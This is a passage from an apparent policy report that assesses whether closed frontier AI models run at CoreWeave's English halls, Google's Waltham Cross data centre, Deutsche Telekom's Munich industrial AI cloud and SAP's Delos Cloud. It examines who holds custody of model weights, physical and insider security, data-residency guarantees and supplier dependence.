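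The dates are slightly better evidence that Microsoft is a tenant. Both English halls opened just before the start of 2025, when one customer made up 85% of CoreWeave's contracted future revenue, according to its letter to shareholders. By the end of the year, no customer made up more than 35%. CoreWeave did not name the dominant customer, but Microsoft is the obvious candidate, and CoreWeave may well have let at least one of the two single-tenant halls to that customer. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so it could be running them in a hall it rents. It could equally be using the hall to train its own models or do research.

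Other possible tenants include the trading firm Jane Street, Google and the French developer Mistral AI, all of which CoreWeave displays as customers on its security page. A trading firm might want its own hall in London as much as an AI developer would. If the tenant is Meta, the hall is more likely to contain Meta's models than those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic is a less likely tenant in Britain, even though it is now a CoreWeave customer. CoreWeave (2026) announced in April that Anthropic would use its cloud to develop and run the Claude models, with the first capacity available later in the year. The company did not give a location, but its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the capacity would be at data centres in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The agreement could expand later, so Anthropic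 might still use CoreWeave's British data centres, but nothing announced so far suggests that it does.

CoreWeave said in the same announcement that nine of the ten leading AI model providers now used its platform. It is therefore quite plausible that a frontier developer is behind one of the English contracts. But because the claim covers almost every leading provider, it is little help in identifying which developer that is, or whether the hall runs inference.

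On the four-step scale, Crawley and Docklands rate as "possible". They have suitable chips and have been running for about two years, but every link to a frontier developer comes from CoreWeave's business elsewhere. The single-tenant label doesn't raise the grade, because any customer with enough money could rent a zone. A credible report that Microsoft or OpenAI had rented one of the halls to run OpenAI's models would raise the grade to "probable". The "sovereign" deployment rates as "no evidence", as do the Scottish data centres.

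The uncertainty about tenants makes it unclear who has custody of the models. If OpenAI rented the Crawley hall directly, the main companies in control would be Digital Realty (the building), CoreWeave (the machines) and OpenAI (the model). If Microsoft rented it and ran OpenAI's models there, Microsoft would control the programs on the servers and its Azure customers' accounts, which would put another company between OpenAI and its weights. A British Azure customer could not tell from CoreWeave's documents whether its prompts ever passed through Crawley.

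### Sweden and Denmark

CoreWeave also rents data halls in the Nordic countries, including at Øvrebø in Norway. In Sweden, it first worked with the landlord EcoDataCenter on a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which CoreWeave described as a training cluster. It has since signed a colocation agreement with another Swedish company, Conapto, for two campuses in Stockholm. The first capacity there is already live, according to Telecompaper's *CoreWeave expands AI cloud capacity in Sweden with Conapto deal*.

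CoreWeave expanded to Denmark in October 2026. Børsen's *Amerikansk AI-gigant åbner datacenter i København* (2026) reports that the company had put most of a planned 22.5 megawatts into use in Copenhagen, its first Danish site. Sina's *CoreWeave(CRWV.US)AI算力再扩容* (2026) identifies the building as DEN01, which belongs to the data-centre company atNorth. The site is almost the size of the whole Crawley campus. Neither report identifies a tenant.

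## Google's own data centre at Waltham Cross

At Waltham Cross, just north of London, Google owns the building, runs the computers, designs the AI chips and develops the Gemini models. At Crawley, by contrast, a developer would have to trust CoreWeave with the machines and Digital Realty with physical access to the building. Because Waltham Cross has no outside host, the people most likely to gain access to a model there are Google's own staff, its suppliers and remote intruders.

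### The building and its chips

Google bought the land in 2020. Its managing director for Britain announced the plans for the 33-acre site in January 2024 (Weinstein, 2024, *Our $1 billion investment in a new UK data centre*). Satellite images show builders clearing the land at about the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Google Waltham Cross*. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, opened the data centre on 16 September 2025.

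Epoch AI estimates that the site has 88 megawatts of IT power, more than three times the capacity of the whole Crawley campus, and computing power equal to about 124,000 H100s. It assumes the chips are TPU v6e, an AI processor that Google designs for itself. A detailed satellite image from April 2026 showed no expansion since the opening.

A v6e chip is slightly slower than an H100, so the estimate works out to about 133,000 chips, at roughly 660 watts each. Each chip has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need at least 32 chips, spread over four machines. The building could hold thousands of copies of the model.

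The true number of chips may be lower, because Epoch AI's figures seem to leave no power for ordinary servers. At the opening, Google (2025) said the site would help meet demand for "AI-powered services like Google Cloud, Workspace, Search and Maps". Those services need many ordinary servers as well as AI chips. If half the power went to ordinary servers, the site would have the equivalent of about 62,000 H100s.

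The published costs also cover different things. On its web page about the site, Google gives £5 billion as the "investment to date", but that figure covers two years of spending across Britain, including research at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The $1 billion that Google announced in 2024 is probably closer to the cost of the building. Epoch AI's estimate of $3.3 billion presumably includes the chips.

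Epoch AI lists Google as the confirmed owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as their "speculative" user. The evidence for DeepMind is thin. Google's opening announcement, *Our new Waltham Cross data center* (2025), mentions DeepMind only as one of the things the £5 billion will pay for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a wide range for DeepMind's computing power because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips overall among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

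This uncertainty matters less than the unknown tenant at Crawley, because Google has custody of any Gemini model at Waltham Cross, whichever division uses the chips.

### Processing Gemini requests in the UK

Google did not mention Gemini when it listed the services that Waltham Cross supports. But it sells Gemini through Google Cloud and builds it into Workspace and Search, so the list is reasonable evidence that Gemini runs there. Google also offers to process Gemini requests within the UK, which might look like better evidence.

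A business that buys Gemini through Google Cloud chooses an endpoint, the network address to which it sends prompts. If it chooses the global endpoint, Google Cloud may process the prompts anywhere in the world. The EU endpoint keeps processing inside the European Union, which rules out Waltham Cross. The London endpoint keeps processing in the UK, but only for models covered by Google's commitment to process prompts there.

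Most of the newest models are not included:

| Model | Guaranteed UK processing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, since 2025 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes, with reserved capacity |
| Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | None announced |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None announced; available for the US, EU, Canada and Japan |
| Gemini 4 (Hydrogen, Neon, Argon and Carbon) | None announced |

ITPro's *Google Cloud announces new data residency flexibility for UK firms* reports that Google announced the UK option for 2.5 Flash at its London summit in 2025. According to the specifications in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, customers can get UK processing for 3.5 Flash by reserving capacity in advance, but the standard pay-as-you-go service covers only the global, US and EU endpoints. A small firm that pays per request therefore can't get guaranteed UK processing.

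When 3.8 Flash came out in September, Google Cloud promised regional processing only for the US and the EU (*Gemini 3.8 Flash*). It added Canada and Japan on 9 November, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The notes up to 23 November don't record the same step for Britain, but this isn't conclusive, because they also omit the arrival of 3.5 Flash in London.

Customers who must keep processing in one country can get stuck on older models. The developer of a Canadian family wellness app described the problem in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*. Google had told the developer that 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026, but the suggested replacements seemed to offer only global, US or EU processing. Google has since added 3.8 Flash in Canada. A British customer in the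 same position could move to 3.5 Flash, which Google may retire from May 2027.

Even for the models the guarantee covers, Google Cloud's *Supported capabilities* limits it to a list of features and contains no promise about where Google processes anything else. Google Cloud's contract terms exclude Grounding with Google Search, which lets Gemini search the web. A London customer who turns it on may be sending part of the work abroad.

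The guarantee for 3.5 Flash is strong evidence that a copy of the weights is somewhere in Britain, but much weaker evidence that one is at Waltham Cross. Google Cloud's *Locations for machine learning services* lists the region only as "London, United Kingdom". Google opened that region in 2017, eight years before the new building. In 2024 it also offered UK processing for an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as it announced in *Data residency for machine learning processing to be made available*. It must therefore have had at least one other suitable data centre in the country.

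That other data centre may not belong to Google. Google Cloud keeps some of its servers in other companies' buildings, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the landlord's security. A prompt that stays in Britain could therefore go to a rented hall, like CoreWeave's at Crawley.

Telco Magazine's *Google Cloud Expands UK AI with Waltham Cross Centre* presented the UK processing of Gemini 2.5 Flash as part of what the new site offered, but Google was already offering that service before the building opened.

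On the four-step scale, it is "probable" that some version of Gemini runs at Waltham Cross. The site is operating, and Google, a frontier developer, owns the chips and says the building supports AI services that include Gemini.

Gemini 4, Google's most capable model family, is graded only "possible". Google could be running it at Waltham Cross for its own products or for customers of the global endpoint, but no public evidence shows that it does. The same goes for Anthropic's Claude models, which Google Cloud also sells. Google lists Belgium and the Netherlands, but not the UK, among the places where it may commit to processing Claude requests. If Claude did run at Waltham Cross, Google would be an outside host, with Anthropic's weights on its machines.

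### From the fence to the shredder

Google describes six layers of physical security for its data centres in Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security*. ServeTheHome, a technology site, adds some detail about the last two. Somebody walking in from the road would meet them in this order:

1. Signs and a fence mark the edge of the property.
2. An anti-climb fence and a vehicle crash barrier protect the building, with thermal cameras and guards on patrol day and night.
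3. Everyone who enters the building needs authorisation. They pass several checkpoints, where guards or machines check their badges and scan their irises.
4. Security staff watch the whole site from an operations centre at all hours.
5. Only technicians and engineers who need to be on a particular server floor may enter it, and they must prove their identity in more than one way.
6. Only authorised staff may enter the room where Google destroys old disks. Other technicians pass the disks in from outside.

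The last layer is relevant to model weights because an old disk could still contain a copy of them. Google tracks every disk by barcode from the day it arrives. When a disk retires, staff overwrite it with zeros and check that nothing is left, according to an undated white paper from Google Cloud. If they can't erase a disk, they lock it away until they can destroy it. A crusher bends the disk, and a shredder then breaks it into small pieces.

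Google doesn't mention contractors in its account of the six layers. They must need authorisation like everyone else, but it is unclear whether the guards, cleaners and cooling engineers work for Google or other firms. More than 250 companies helped build Waltham Cross, and some probably still maintain the equipment they installed.

Google has said that only one percent of its employees get to visit a data centre. Its parent company has more than 180,000 employees, so one percent would be about 1,800 people across all its sites. The figure doesn't include contractors, and most visitors would have no reason to touch a server.

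All of this describes Google's data centres in general. Google has published details of the cooling, waste heat, electricity supply and jobs at Waltham Cross, but not of the guards, server floors or chips there. It is safe to assume that the new building has the usual six layers of security, but the number of people allowed onto its server floors is unknown.

Google also plans for cases where the layers fail. In Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center*, last updated in May 2024, Google says it models attackers who already have permission to be on the server floor. Such a person has passed every guard and scanner, so the remaining protection has to come from the machines.

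Google has more control over those machines than CoreWeave has over its own. It designs the circuit boards, the network equipment and a security chip called Titan, which helps check that a server is running approved software. But other companies manufacture the parts, so Google still depends on suppliers, which it says it vets.

### Staff access to the weights

An engineer with the right permissions could copy a model without visiting Waltham Cross. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account, and a jury later convicted him. The charges did not concern model weights, but copying the files required only a work computer and legitimate access.

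Google's main public commitments on protecting weights are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), currently version 3.1, dated 17 April. It sets out which dangerous abilities Google tests its models for and how well it should protect a model that has them. Google takes its security levels from RAND, whose scale runs from 1 to 5. Level 2 is meant to stop most professional attackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

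Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help someone cause severe harm through cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google's examples include background checks for people with sensitive access, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an attack at any hour.

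The higher levels depend on how much a model can speed up AI research. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. At that level, Google might add measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that nobody could reach the weights on their own. It recommends level 4 for a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Google lists better data-centre security among the possible measures only at level 4.

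A model that had reached only the misuse thresholds could therefore meet the recommendation even if a single trusted engineer could copy it. Google's protections may well be stricter, since it says its security commonly exceeds these minimums. But it does not disclose in the framework how many people can read Gemini's weights, where they work or whether they need a colleague's approval.

The commitments are also flexible. Google follows the aims of RAND's levels but not RAND's lists of measures. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. That makes some sense, because guarding one model does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But poor security at a competitor could then justify lower standards at Google.

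An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed Security Level 2+ as an improvement but criticised the framework for relying on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability. The Waltham Cross site has the same weakness, because Google keeps all the records and no second company has both the means and a reason to check them. At Crawley, a developer could at least check CoreWeave's records.

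### What customers can control

Google gives its cloud customers several ways to watch or limit what its staff do. Suppose that a British bank uses Gemini 3.5 Flash through the London endpoint and stores some documents with Google. It could use three main controls:

- Access Transparency gives the bank a log of the occasions when Google staff access its content.
- Access Approval, where a service supports it, makes staff ask the bank's permission first.
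- With customer-managed encryption keys, the bank controls the key that unlocks its stored data. Google also has a service for keys that a customer keeps with another company, outside Google's systems.

Google lists the logs and the customer-managed keys among the security controls for 3.5 Flash, but the available controls vary across the platform. Google's Agent Registry, a catalogue of customers' AI agents, supported neither Access Transparency nor Access Approval when Google released it in June 2026.

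Each control protects the bank's data. If a support engineer opened one of the bank's documents, the bank would see a log entry. If the bank withdrew its key, Google could no longer decrypt the stored files. The key does less to protect a prompt while Gemini is answering it, unless the chips use confidential computing.

None of the controls covers Gemini's weights, because Google owns the weights and holds the keys to them. If an engineer copied the weights, the bank would get no log entry and no request for approval. Withdrawing the bank's key would not stop Gemini from running for anyone else.

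A customer that trains Gemini further on its own examples is a partial exception. Google lets customers protect these tuned models with their own keys, so the bank could lock its own version but not the original Gemini. However, Google serves tuned Gemini 3 models only from its US, EU and global endpoints, so the bank would lose the guarantee of UK processing.

Google decides who may use Gemini. For example, it offers a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon only to organisations it has approved. It can also cut customers off. In November 2026 it introduced labels that let a Gemini reseller identify which of its users broke the rules, so Google does not have to act against the reseller's whole project.

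Cutting the power at Waltham Cross would be a poor way to stop Gemini, because Google says its data centres automatically shift work to another site when something fails. For customers with a UK guarantee, that other site would also need to be in Britain. A customer that wants control of the building can have some Google systems installed on its own premises. At Waltham Cross, anyone who wants to enter the hall, obtain the weights or stop the service, including a British or American court, has to go through Google.

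## Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia's industrial AI cloud in Munich

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, runs what it calls a "sovereign" AI cloud underneath Tucherpark, a district of Munich. Manufacturers use it to train robots, simulate factories and develop their own models. Google does nearly everything itself at Waltham Cross, but in Munich several companies divide the work. German companies run the site, while the chips and much of the software are American.

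### The building and its entrance

Telekom and its IT subsidiary, T-Systems, describe the building as their own. T-Systems' *Industrial AI Cloud* says the chips are in "a Deutsche Telekom data center", and the company's German-language flyer *Bereit für klügere KI-Skalierung* (2025) says the same.

In October 2025 the building's owners, the asset manager Commerz Real and the American property investor Hines, leased it for 13 years to Polarise, a German data-centre company that started in 2024. Commerz Real's *Bavaria's first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026) describes T-Systems only as the "anchor user" of the first stage. T-Systems calls the data centre its own, but the owners are the better source on this point because they signed the lease. T-Systems probably means only that it uses the data centre.

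| Company | Role in Munich |
|---|---|
| Commerz Real and Hines | Own the building |
| Polarise | Rents the building; provides power, cooling and racks |
| Deutsche Telekom and T-Systems | Run the cloud and sell its computing power |
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips and much of the software |
| SAP | Provides a platform for business and government applications |
| Siemens, Daimler Truck and others | Use the cloud for their own programs and data |

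Polarise therefore has the landlord's role, even though it is a tenant itself.

Accounts of who runs the computers also conflict. Polarise "installs and operates the hardware", according to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*. Polarise (2025) described a smaller role for itself, saying it was responsible for the specialised infrastructure "up to the rack", the cabinet that holds the servers, and that Telekom would build its cloud on that basis. Telekom had already listed operations among its own tasks in June 2025, according to Langkamp's *AI Turbo for Gigafactories*. One photograph in Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud* shows the man responsible for the site opening a rack, and another shows a Telekom product manager pulling out a fan.

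Most likely, Polarise manages the electricity, cooling and racks, and T-Systems administers the servers. Polarise's technicians may also install servers and replace broken parts, which would involve regularly handling the machines but wouldn't require a login.

The guards' employer is not publicly known. As leaseholder, Polarise probably controls the outer door. According to *Polarise AI Hub MUC*, an entry in Data Center Map's industry directory, the site follows Telekom's security standards, so Telekom may set the rules for guards that Polarise hires. Langkamp's list of Telekom's tasks also includes "security", but in that context the word could just mean cybersecurity products.

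HypoVereinsbank, a Munich bank, used the building as its data centre until June 2024, and its staff entered through a tunnel under the Eisbach stream. Telekom's executives walked through the same tunnel around the time of the opening. The owners plan to replace it with an above-ground entrance that has offices and a driveway for lorries. The new entrance will make it easier to deliver servers, but guards will probably have more people and vehicles to check.

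### From a third full to sold out

The cloud opened in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and customers were already using over a third of its capacity, according to Kühn's *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*. The rooms were far from finished then, as heise online noted, so Telekom may not have installed all the chips yet.

The first stage was sold out by 9 November. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom announced it would double the number of "high-performance chips", raise the site's power to 20 megawatts and spend just under €250 million. The new chips are B300s, from the same Blackwell Ultra generation as those CoreWeave plans to use in Scotland. The expansion will fill the site, and Telekom is planning a third stage.

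Telekom seems unlikely to be adding another 10,000 chips. Twenty thousand chips would leave 1 kilowatt for each one, about half of what Epoch AI's figures imply for each B200 at Øvrebø. The budget also looks too small. The first stage cost about €1 billion, or €100,000 per chip, whereas €250 million would pay for 10,000 more at only €25,000 each. Some of the gap arises because Telekom had to convert the building first and some of the existing chips are RTX PRO models, which use less power. But the figures would fit better if Telekom were doubling only its more powerful chips, the B200s. T-Systems' chief executive, Ferri Abolhassan, said that customers want the B200s and that the other class is harder to sell. Telekom did not say how many chips it would add or when they would arrive.

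Telekom rates the first stage of the site at 0.5 exaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A hundred B200 chips could reach that speed with 8-bit calculations, so Telekom must be counting much more precise ones, and its figure isn't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Kühn also writes that all 450 million people in the EU could use a chatbot on the site at the same time. A B200 server running the trillion-weight model from the earlier example has space for about 220 open conversations. If all 10,000 chips were B200s, the site could handle about 275,000 conversations. Telekom must have assumed a much smaller model, or that nearly everyone would be idle at any moment.

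Outsiders would struggle to check any of this using satellite images. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units would be of little use because the halls are underground and the Eisbach helps cool them.

### What the customers do there

Siemens runs simulation software on the cloud, partly for its own customers. Schindera writes in *For a sovereign Germany* that Mercedes-Benz and BMW could use it to test designs on "digital twins", detailed computer models of a product or factory. Abolhassan said Daimler Truck tests new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. Munich-based Agile Robots trains models that control robots, and Telekom planned to have one of the company's robots help install the server racks. PhysicsX runs engineering simulations, and Wandelbots develops software for factory robots. Bernhard also lists Currenta, which runs chemical parks, and Noxtua, which makes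 AI for lawyers.

The largest disclosed language project is SOOFI, a European open-weight model with around 100 billion weights. Leibniz University Hannover gave Telekom a contract worth tens of millions of euros to provide the computing power, as described by Langkamp, in *European sovereignty*. Training it on ten trillion tokens would take a single B200 server about 12 years by the rule of thumb used earlier, or a hundred servers about six weeks. (The number of tokens is only an illustration.)

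None of these uses needs an American frontier model on site, but some customers have secret models of their own. Agile Robots trains its models on large amounts of data, and a competitor with a copy of the weights could skip much of that work. Agile Robots therefore has to ask the same questions about Polarise and T-Systems that Anthropic would ask about any company hosting Claude. SOOFI has much less to protect, since its developers intend to publish the model.

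### How T-Systems divides the machines

T-Systems has to keep Siemens's work separate from Daimler Truck's, even when both use the same pool of servers. It does this with vCluster, a program that runs on top of Kubernetes, which CoreWeave also uses. The developer, vCluster Labs, promises every organisation its own "private" AI cloud in *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026).

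Each customer gets a virtual cluster, with its own copy of the Kubernetes management software. In the basic version, starting a program works like this:

1. The customer tells its virtual cluster to start the program.
2. vCluster passes the request to the real cluster underneath.
3. The real cluster finds a server with free chips and starts the program there.

Each customer sees only its own programs and can change its own settings without affecting anyone else. But customers may share the same machines. When vCluster Labs (2026) announced a similar arrangement for Polarise's own cloud in March, it described separate environments "on shared GPU infrastructure" (GPUs are the AI chips). If T-Systems does the same, its customers have less separation than they would in CoreWeave's single-tenant halls in England. T-Systems could increase the separation by reserving whole servers for each customer.

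This separation doesn't keep out the administrator of the underlying cluster that hosts the virtual ones, presumably T-Systems. vCluster Labs, an American company with German founders, supplies the software but does not run the cluster. The core of vCluster is open source, so T-Systems could read the code and keep using it if vCluster Labs disappeared.

### What Nvidia can do after delivery

Nvidia still has a role after supplying the chips, because the cloud also uses its software. T-Systems' flyer says the service includes Nvidia's Run:ai, which divides chips among computing jobs, and AI Enterprise, a package of licensed software for building and running AI. Telekom also uses Nvidia's DSX OS, which helps operators run an AI data centre.

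DSX OS does not seem to put Nvidia in charge of a site. *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how another operator, Aolani, combined it with Rafay's software to divide the machines between customers. Telekom uses vCluster for the same purpose. In both cases, the operator assembled its cloud from several suppliers' software. Nvidia also describes Telekom as responsible for operations in Munich.

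Telekom depends on Nvidia, but that doesn't by itself give Nvidia access to the machines. Similarly, a hospital depends on its scanner manufacturer for parts and repairs, but the manufacturer can't see patients' scans unless the hospital gives it a remote connection or lets in a technician.

If Nvidia stopped dealing with Telekom, the models already running in Munich would keep working, and T-Systems could restart them after a fault. Problems would build up over the following months because Telekom would get no more security fixes for the chips' drivers and firmware, no replacement parts from Nvidia and no B300s for the expansion. It could also lose the right to use AI Enterprise when its licence expired. Some functions might stop sooner if the software has to confirm its licence with Nvidia over the internet.

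One way Nvidia might gain access to a customer's data is through technical support. If a server fails in a way that T-Systems can't explain, Nvidia's engineers may ask for diagnostic files or a remote connection. T-Systems can refuse, remove customers' data first, or watch what the engineers do. The terms of Telekom's support contract with Nvidia are not public, so it is unclear which of these precautions T-Systems takes.

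Updates are the more serious risk, because drivers run with extensive rights on a server. A malicious or tampered-with update could copy data from memory and send it out, even if no Nvidia employee logged in. T-Systems can install each update on a few machines first and block the servers from contacting unknown addresses, but it can't fully inspect the update because Nvidia keeps some of the code secret. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no back doors or kill switches, and there is no public evidence that it has used an update to reach anyone's data in Munich.

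The directory Data Center Map lists Nvidia as a tenant at the site alongside Telekom. If Nvidia had its own machines in the building, its staff would have a reason to enter it, but neither company has announced that it does. Nvidia may be listed only because it supplied the chips.

Telekom may become less dependent on Nvidia over time. On 10 November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced two open-source projects for managing Kubernetes on its chips. An operator that used them could maintain the code itself, though there is no sign yet that Telekom does. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also announced that the site would use chips from Sparxity, a Dresden start-up (Bayerische Staatszeitung). T-Systems would then have to trust Sparxity's updates too.

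### Which models run in Munich

Abolhassan said in November that there were 40 models in the "factory", but he didn't list them. The closest thing to a list is the catalogue of T-Systems' AI Foundation Services, which gives customers access to more than 30 models through a single connection. T-Systems' *Available Models* gave a location for each of the 37 entries in August 2026:

| Where the model runs | Entries | Models |
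|---|---|---|
| T-Systems' own cloud, Germany | 11 | GPT-OSS, Llama, Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen, GLM, Mistral Small and four small models for search and speech |
| Google Cloud, Europe | 17 | Claude (10 entries), Gemini (6) and Mistral Medium |
| Microsoft Azure, Sweden and France | 9 | GPT-5, later GPT models and other OpenAI models |

All 11 models on T-Systems' own cloud are open-weight. The other 26 are closed, and 25 of those are American. These counts include a few models twice because they have two prices. The division was the same in late November, when T-Systems' *FAQ* confirmed that the company forwards requests for closed models to Microsoft or Google.

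T-Systems is therefore only a reseller of Claude, much like Cadran in the Antwerp example. It can close a customer's account, but it has no copy of Claude's weights.

This casts doubt on the figure of 40 models. Abolhassan may have counted the whole catalogue, most of which runs elsewhere, or included industrial models that are not in it. Either way, the figure is not evidence that a closed American model runs in Munich.

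It isn't certain that the open-weight models run at the Munich site. T-Systems says they run on its T Cloud in Germany but doesn't name a building. Deutsche Telekom was already offering the service with more than 15 models in February 2025, a year before the site opened, so T-Systems must have had other suitable machines. Some of the models probably run in Munich now, because Telekom has so many of its AI chips there.

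The newer open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In mid-November, T-Systems' *AI Foundation Services* featured six models on the company's own cloud. Four were Chinese (two versions of GLM, one of DeepSeek and one of Qwen), and only one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, was American.

The August catalogue lists "EU" as the place of data processing for each of the closed models, but T-Systems warns on the same page that Microsoft and Google may use subcontractors anywhere in the world. T-Systems' *Enterprise Trust* leaves the location to the outside provider and says it "may be worldwide". T-Systems' security certificates for its own cloud don't cover these models.

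The catalogue has a machine-readable entry for each model that lists the country and whether an outside company hosts the model. A hospital could use this to set its software to reject any model hosted by an outside company.

### What became of Perplexity's plan

Perplexity, an American AI search company, looked like the customer most likely to bring a well-known American service to Munich. In November 2025, it planned to use the site to answer German users' requests within Germany, according to Schindera's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, spoke at the launch in Berlin.

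There is no public sign that this has happened. Kühn did not mention Perplexity when the site opened in February, and Bernhard did not list it among the users in November. But that list was incomplete, and it also left out the drone maker Quantum Systems, another of the first partners. Perplexity may still be a customer, or the plan may have lapsed.

Even if Perplexity did use the Munich data center, it might not bring a closed frontier model. It could run its own models there, which it has built on open-weight ones. It accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models over the network, and would need the developer's agreement to install one in Telekom's data center.

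### An American model with nothing to steal

OpenAI does not need to guard the weights of GPT-OSS 120B when the model runs on a German company's machines, because it published them in August 2025. They take up about 60 gigabytes, so they fit in the memory of a single RTX PRO chip.

OpenAI would lose nothing if a technician stole a disk with the model on it. It also has no control over T-Systems' copy. T-Systems can start the model without a key from OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts, count the users or switch the model off. A developer can attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does for Llama, but would have to enforce them in court.

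T-Systems says that neither Telekom nor anyone else can see prompts to its own models, and that it does not store them permanently. By default, it briefly caches the beginnings of prompts so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again, but customers can turn this off. Unless the chips use confidential computing, customers have to trust T-Systems to do what it says.

They also rely on T-Systems to run the right model. Someone with access to the stored weights could alter them to make the model give false answers to certain questions. T-Systems could detect this by comparing its copy with the published one, a check that outsiders can't make for a closed model.

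A company may keep its own version of an open-weight model private. If Daimler Truck trained GPT-OSS further on its own test data, the new weights would contain knowledge that its competitors don't have. Who holds the weights would then matter again, though to Daimler Truck rather than OpenAI.

### How sovereign the site is

T-Systems advertises the Industrial AI Cloud with the line "Powered by NVIDIA. Secured by European sovereignty." It presents the service as a remedy for dependence on AI from outside the EU. Telekom and SAP also call their joint offering the "Deutschland-Stack", which Kühn explains is the name of a German government initiative to make public IT independent of foreign providers. The Munich cloud is not sovereign in the sense of being independent of foreign suppliers, because its chips and much of its software come from outside the EU.

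The word is more accurate for control of access. Polarise, a German company, leases and runs the building, and Telekom, also German, has staff in the halls. Hines, an American property investor, owns part of the building, but such investors do not normally enter their tenants' server rooms. Nvidia's engineers might visit to make repairs, presumably with Telekom's permission. Nobody has published who guards the door or keeps the entry records, which is the main gap in the evidence.

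Administration is probably the strongest part of the claim. T-Systems appears to manage the servers, and no American company is known to have a standing login. At Crawley, by contrast, CoreWeave supplies the operating system and probably does some of the administration from the United States. The difference would be smaller if T-Systems gave suppliers remote access for support, so the terms of its contracts with them matter.

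Who controls access depends on the model. For an open-weight model on its own machines, T-Systems can open or close accounts, and the model's developer can't overrule it, though Polarise could still shut everything down by cutting the power. For Claude or a closed GPT model, T-Systems can open the account, but Google or Microsoft has to accept the request, and the developer can withdraw the model. T-Systems still describes the whole catalogue as a "sovereign AI platform". A free trial key works for both kinds of model, so a customer could move from German machines to an American cloud simply by choosing a different model.

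On the four-step scale, the Munich site rates as "no evidence" for a closed American frontier model. Its hardware is good enough, since one B200 server could hold the trillion-weight model, but no public information connects the site with a closed American frontier model. T-Systems says it sends requests for Claude, Gemini and the closed GPT models to Google Cloud or Azure. German clouds built specifically to offer OpenAI's models are separate projects. T-Systems also offers to host additional models on dedicated chips, so a developer willing to hand over its weights could probably rent space there.

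## European-run clouds that offer closed American models

T-Systems forwards requests for Claude and OpenAI's closed models to Google and Microsoft, so it has no copy of those models in Munich. To run such a model itself, a European operator would need a working copy of the weights from the developer. SAP and OpenAI planned a service of this kind for German public employees, on a cloud run by a German company. Amazon has opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, and Google sells a system that works without an outside connection. Since 2 December 2026, Amazon has also offered to run Claude in a customer's own data centre.

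In early December there was no clear public evidence that a closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google was running in Europe under any of these arrangements. The arrangements divide control differently, which helps explain why developers are cautious.

### Delos Cloud

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, sells cloud services to German public bodies from data centres in Germany. It uses the software behind Microsoft's Azure. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, which would give public employees access to OpenAI's models through Delos. They planned to launch it in 2026 (OpenAI and SAP, 2025).

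Delos seems to be attracting customers. The consultancy Sopra Steria became a partner in June to help public bodies move to Delos (Mittelstand Cafe, *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud*, 2026), and BCC followed in October (Mittelstand Cafe, *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance*, 2026). Both reports are press releases from companies that sell migration help, so they are better evidence that these firms expect demand than that many offices have moved. There is no public sign that the OpenAI service has started, and it rates as "no evidence" on the four-step scale.

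Delos's own staff administer the cloud, while Microsoft supplies the software. Delos or its landlord would decide who enters the data halls. Microsoft's influence would come mainly through its updates, which Delos is meant to check before installing. The risk is the same as with Nvidia's drivers in Munich, but Delos has much more code to check, because Azure's software manages the accounts, storage and network as well as the chips. If Delos rejected an update, its cloud would keep any flaw the update was meant to fix.

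OpenAI's weights would probably be on site. Delos could forward prompts to Microsoft's ordinary cloud, as T-Systems does, but that would undermine the promise of a separate government cloud. SAP also planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips, which it would hardly need for forwarding. If these were B200s, they would fill 500 servers and could handle about 110,000 open conversations with the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Germany has more than five million public employees, so about one in fifty could use the service at once.

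Delos could close an office's account or shut down the whole service. OpenAI's power to stop the service would depend on who held the key. If OpenAI kept it, as Larkspur does in the Antwerp example, OpenAI could prevent the next restart. If Delos held it, OpenAI would have to rely on its contract. Microsoft could stop sending updates, but that alone would not shut the service down.

### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

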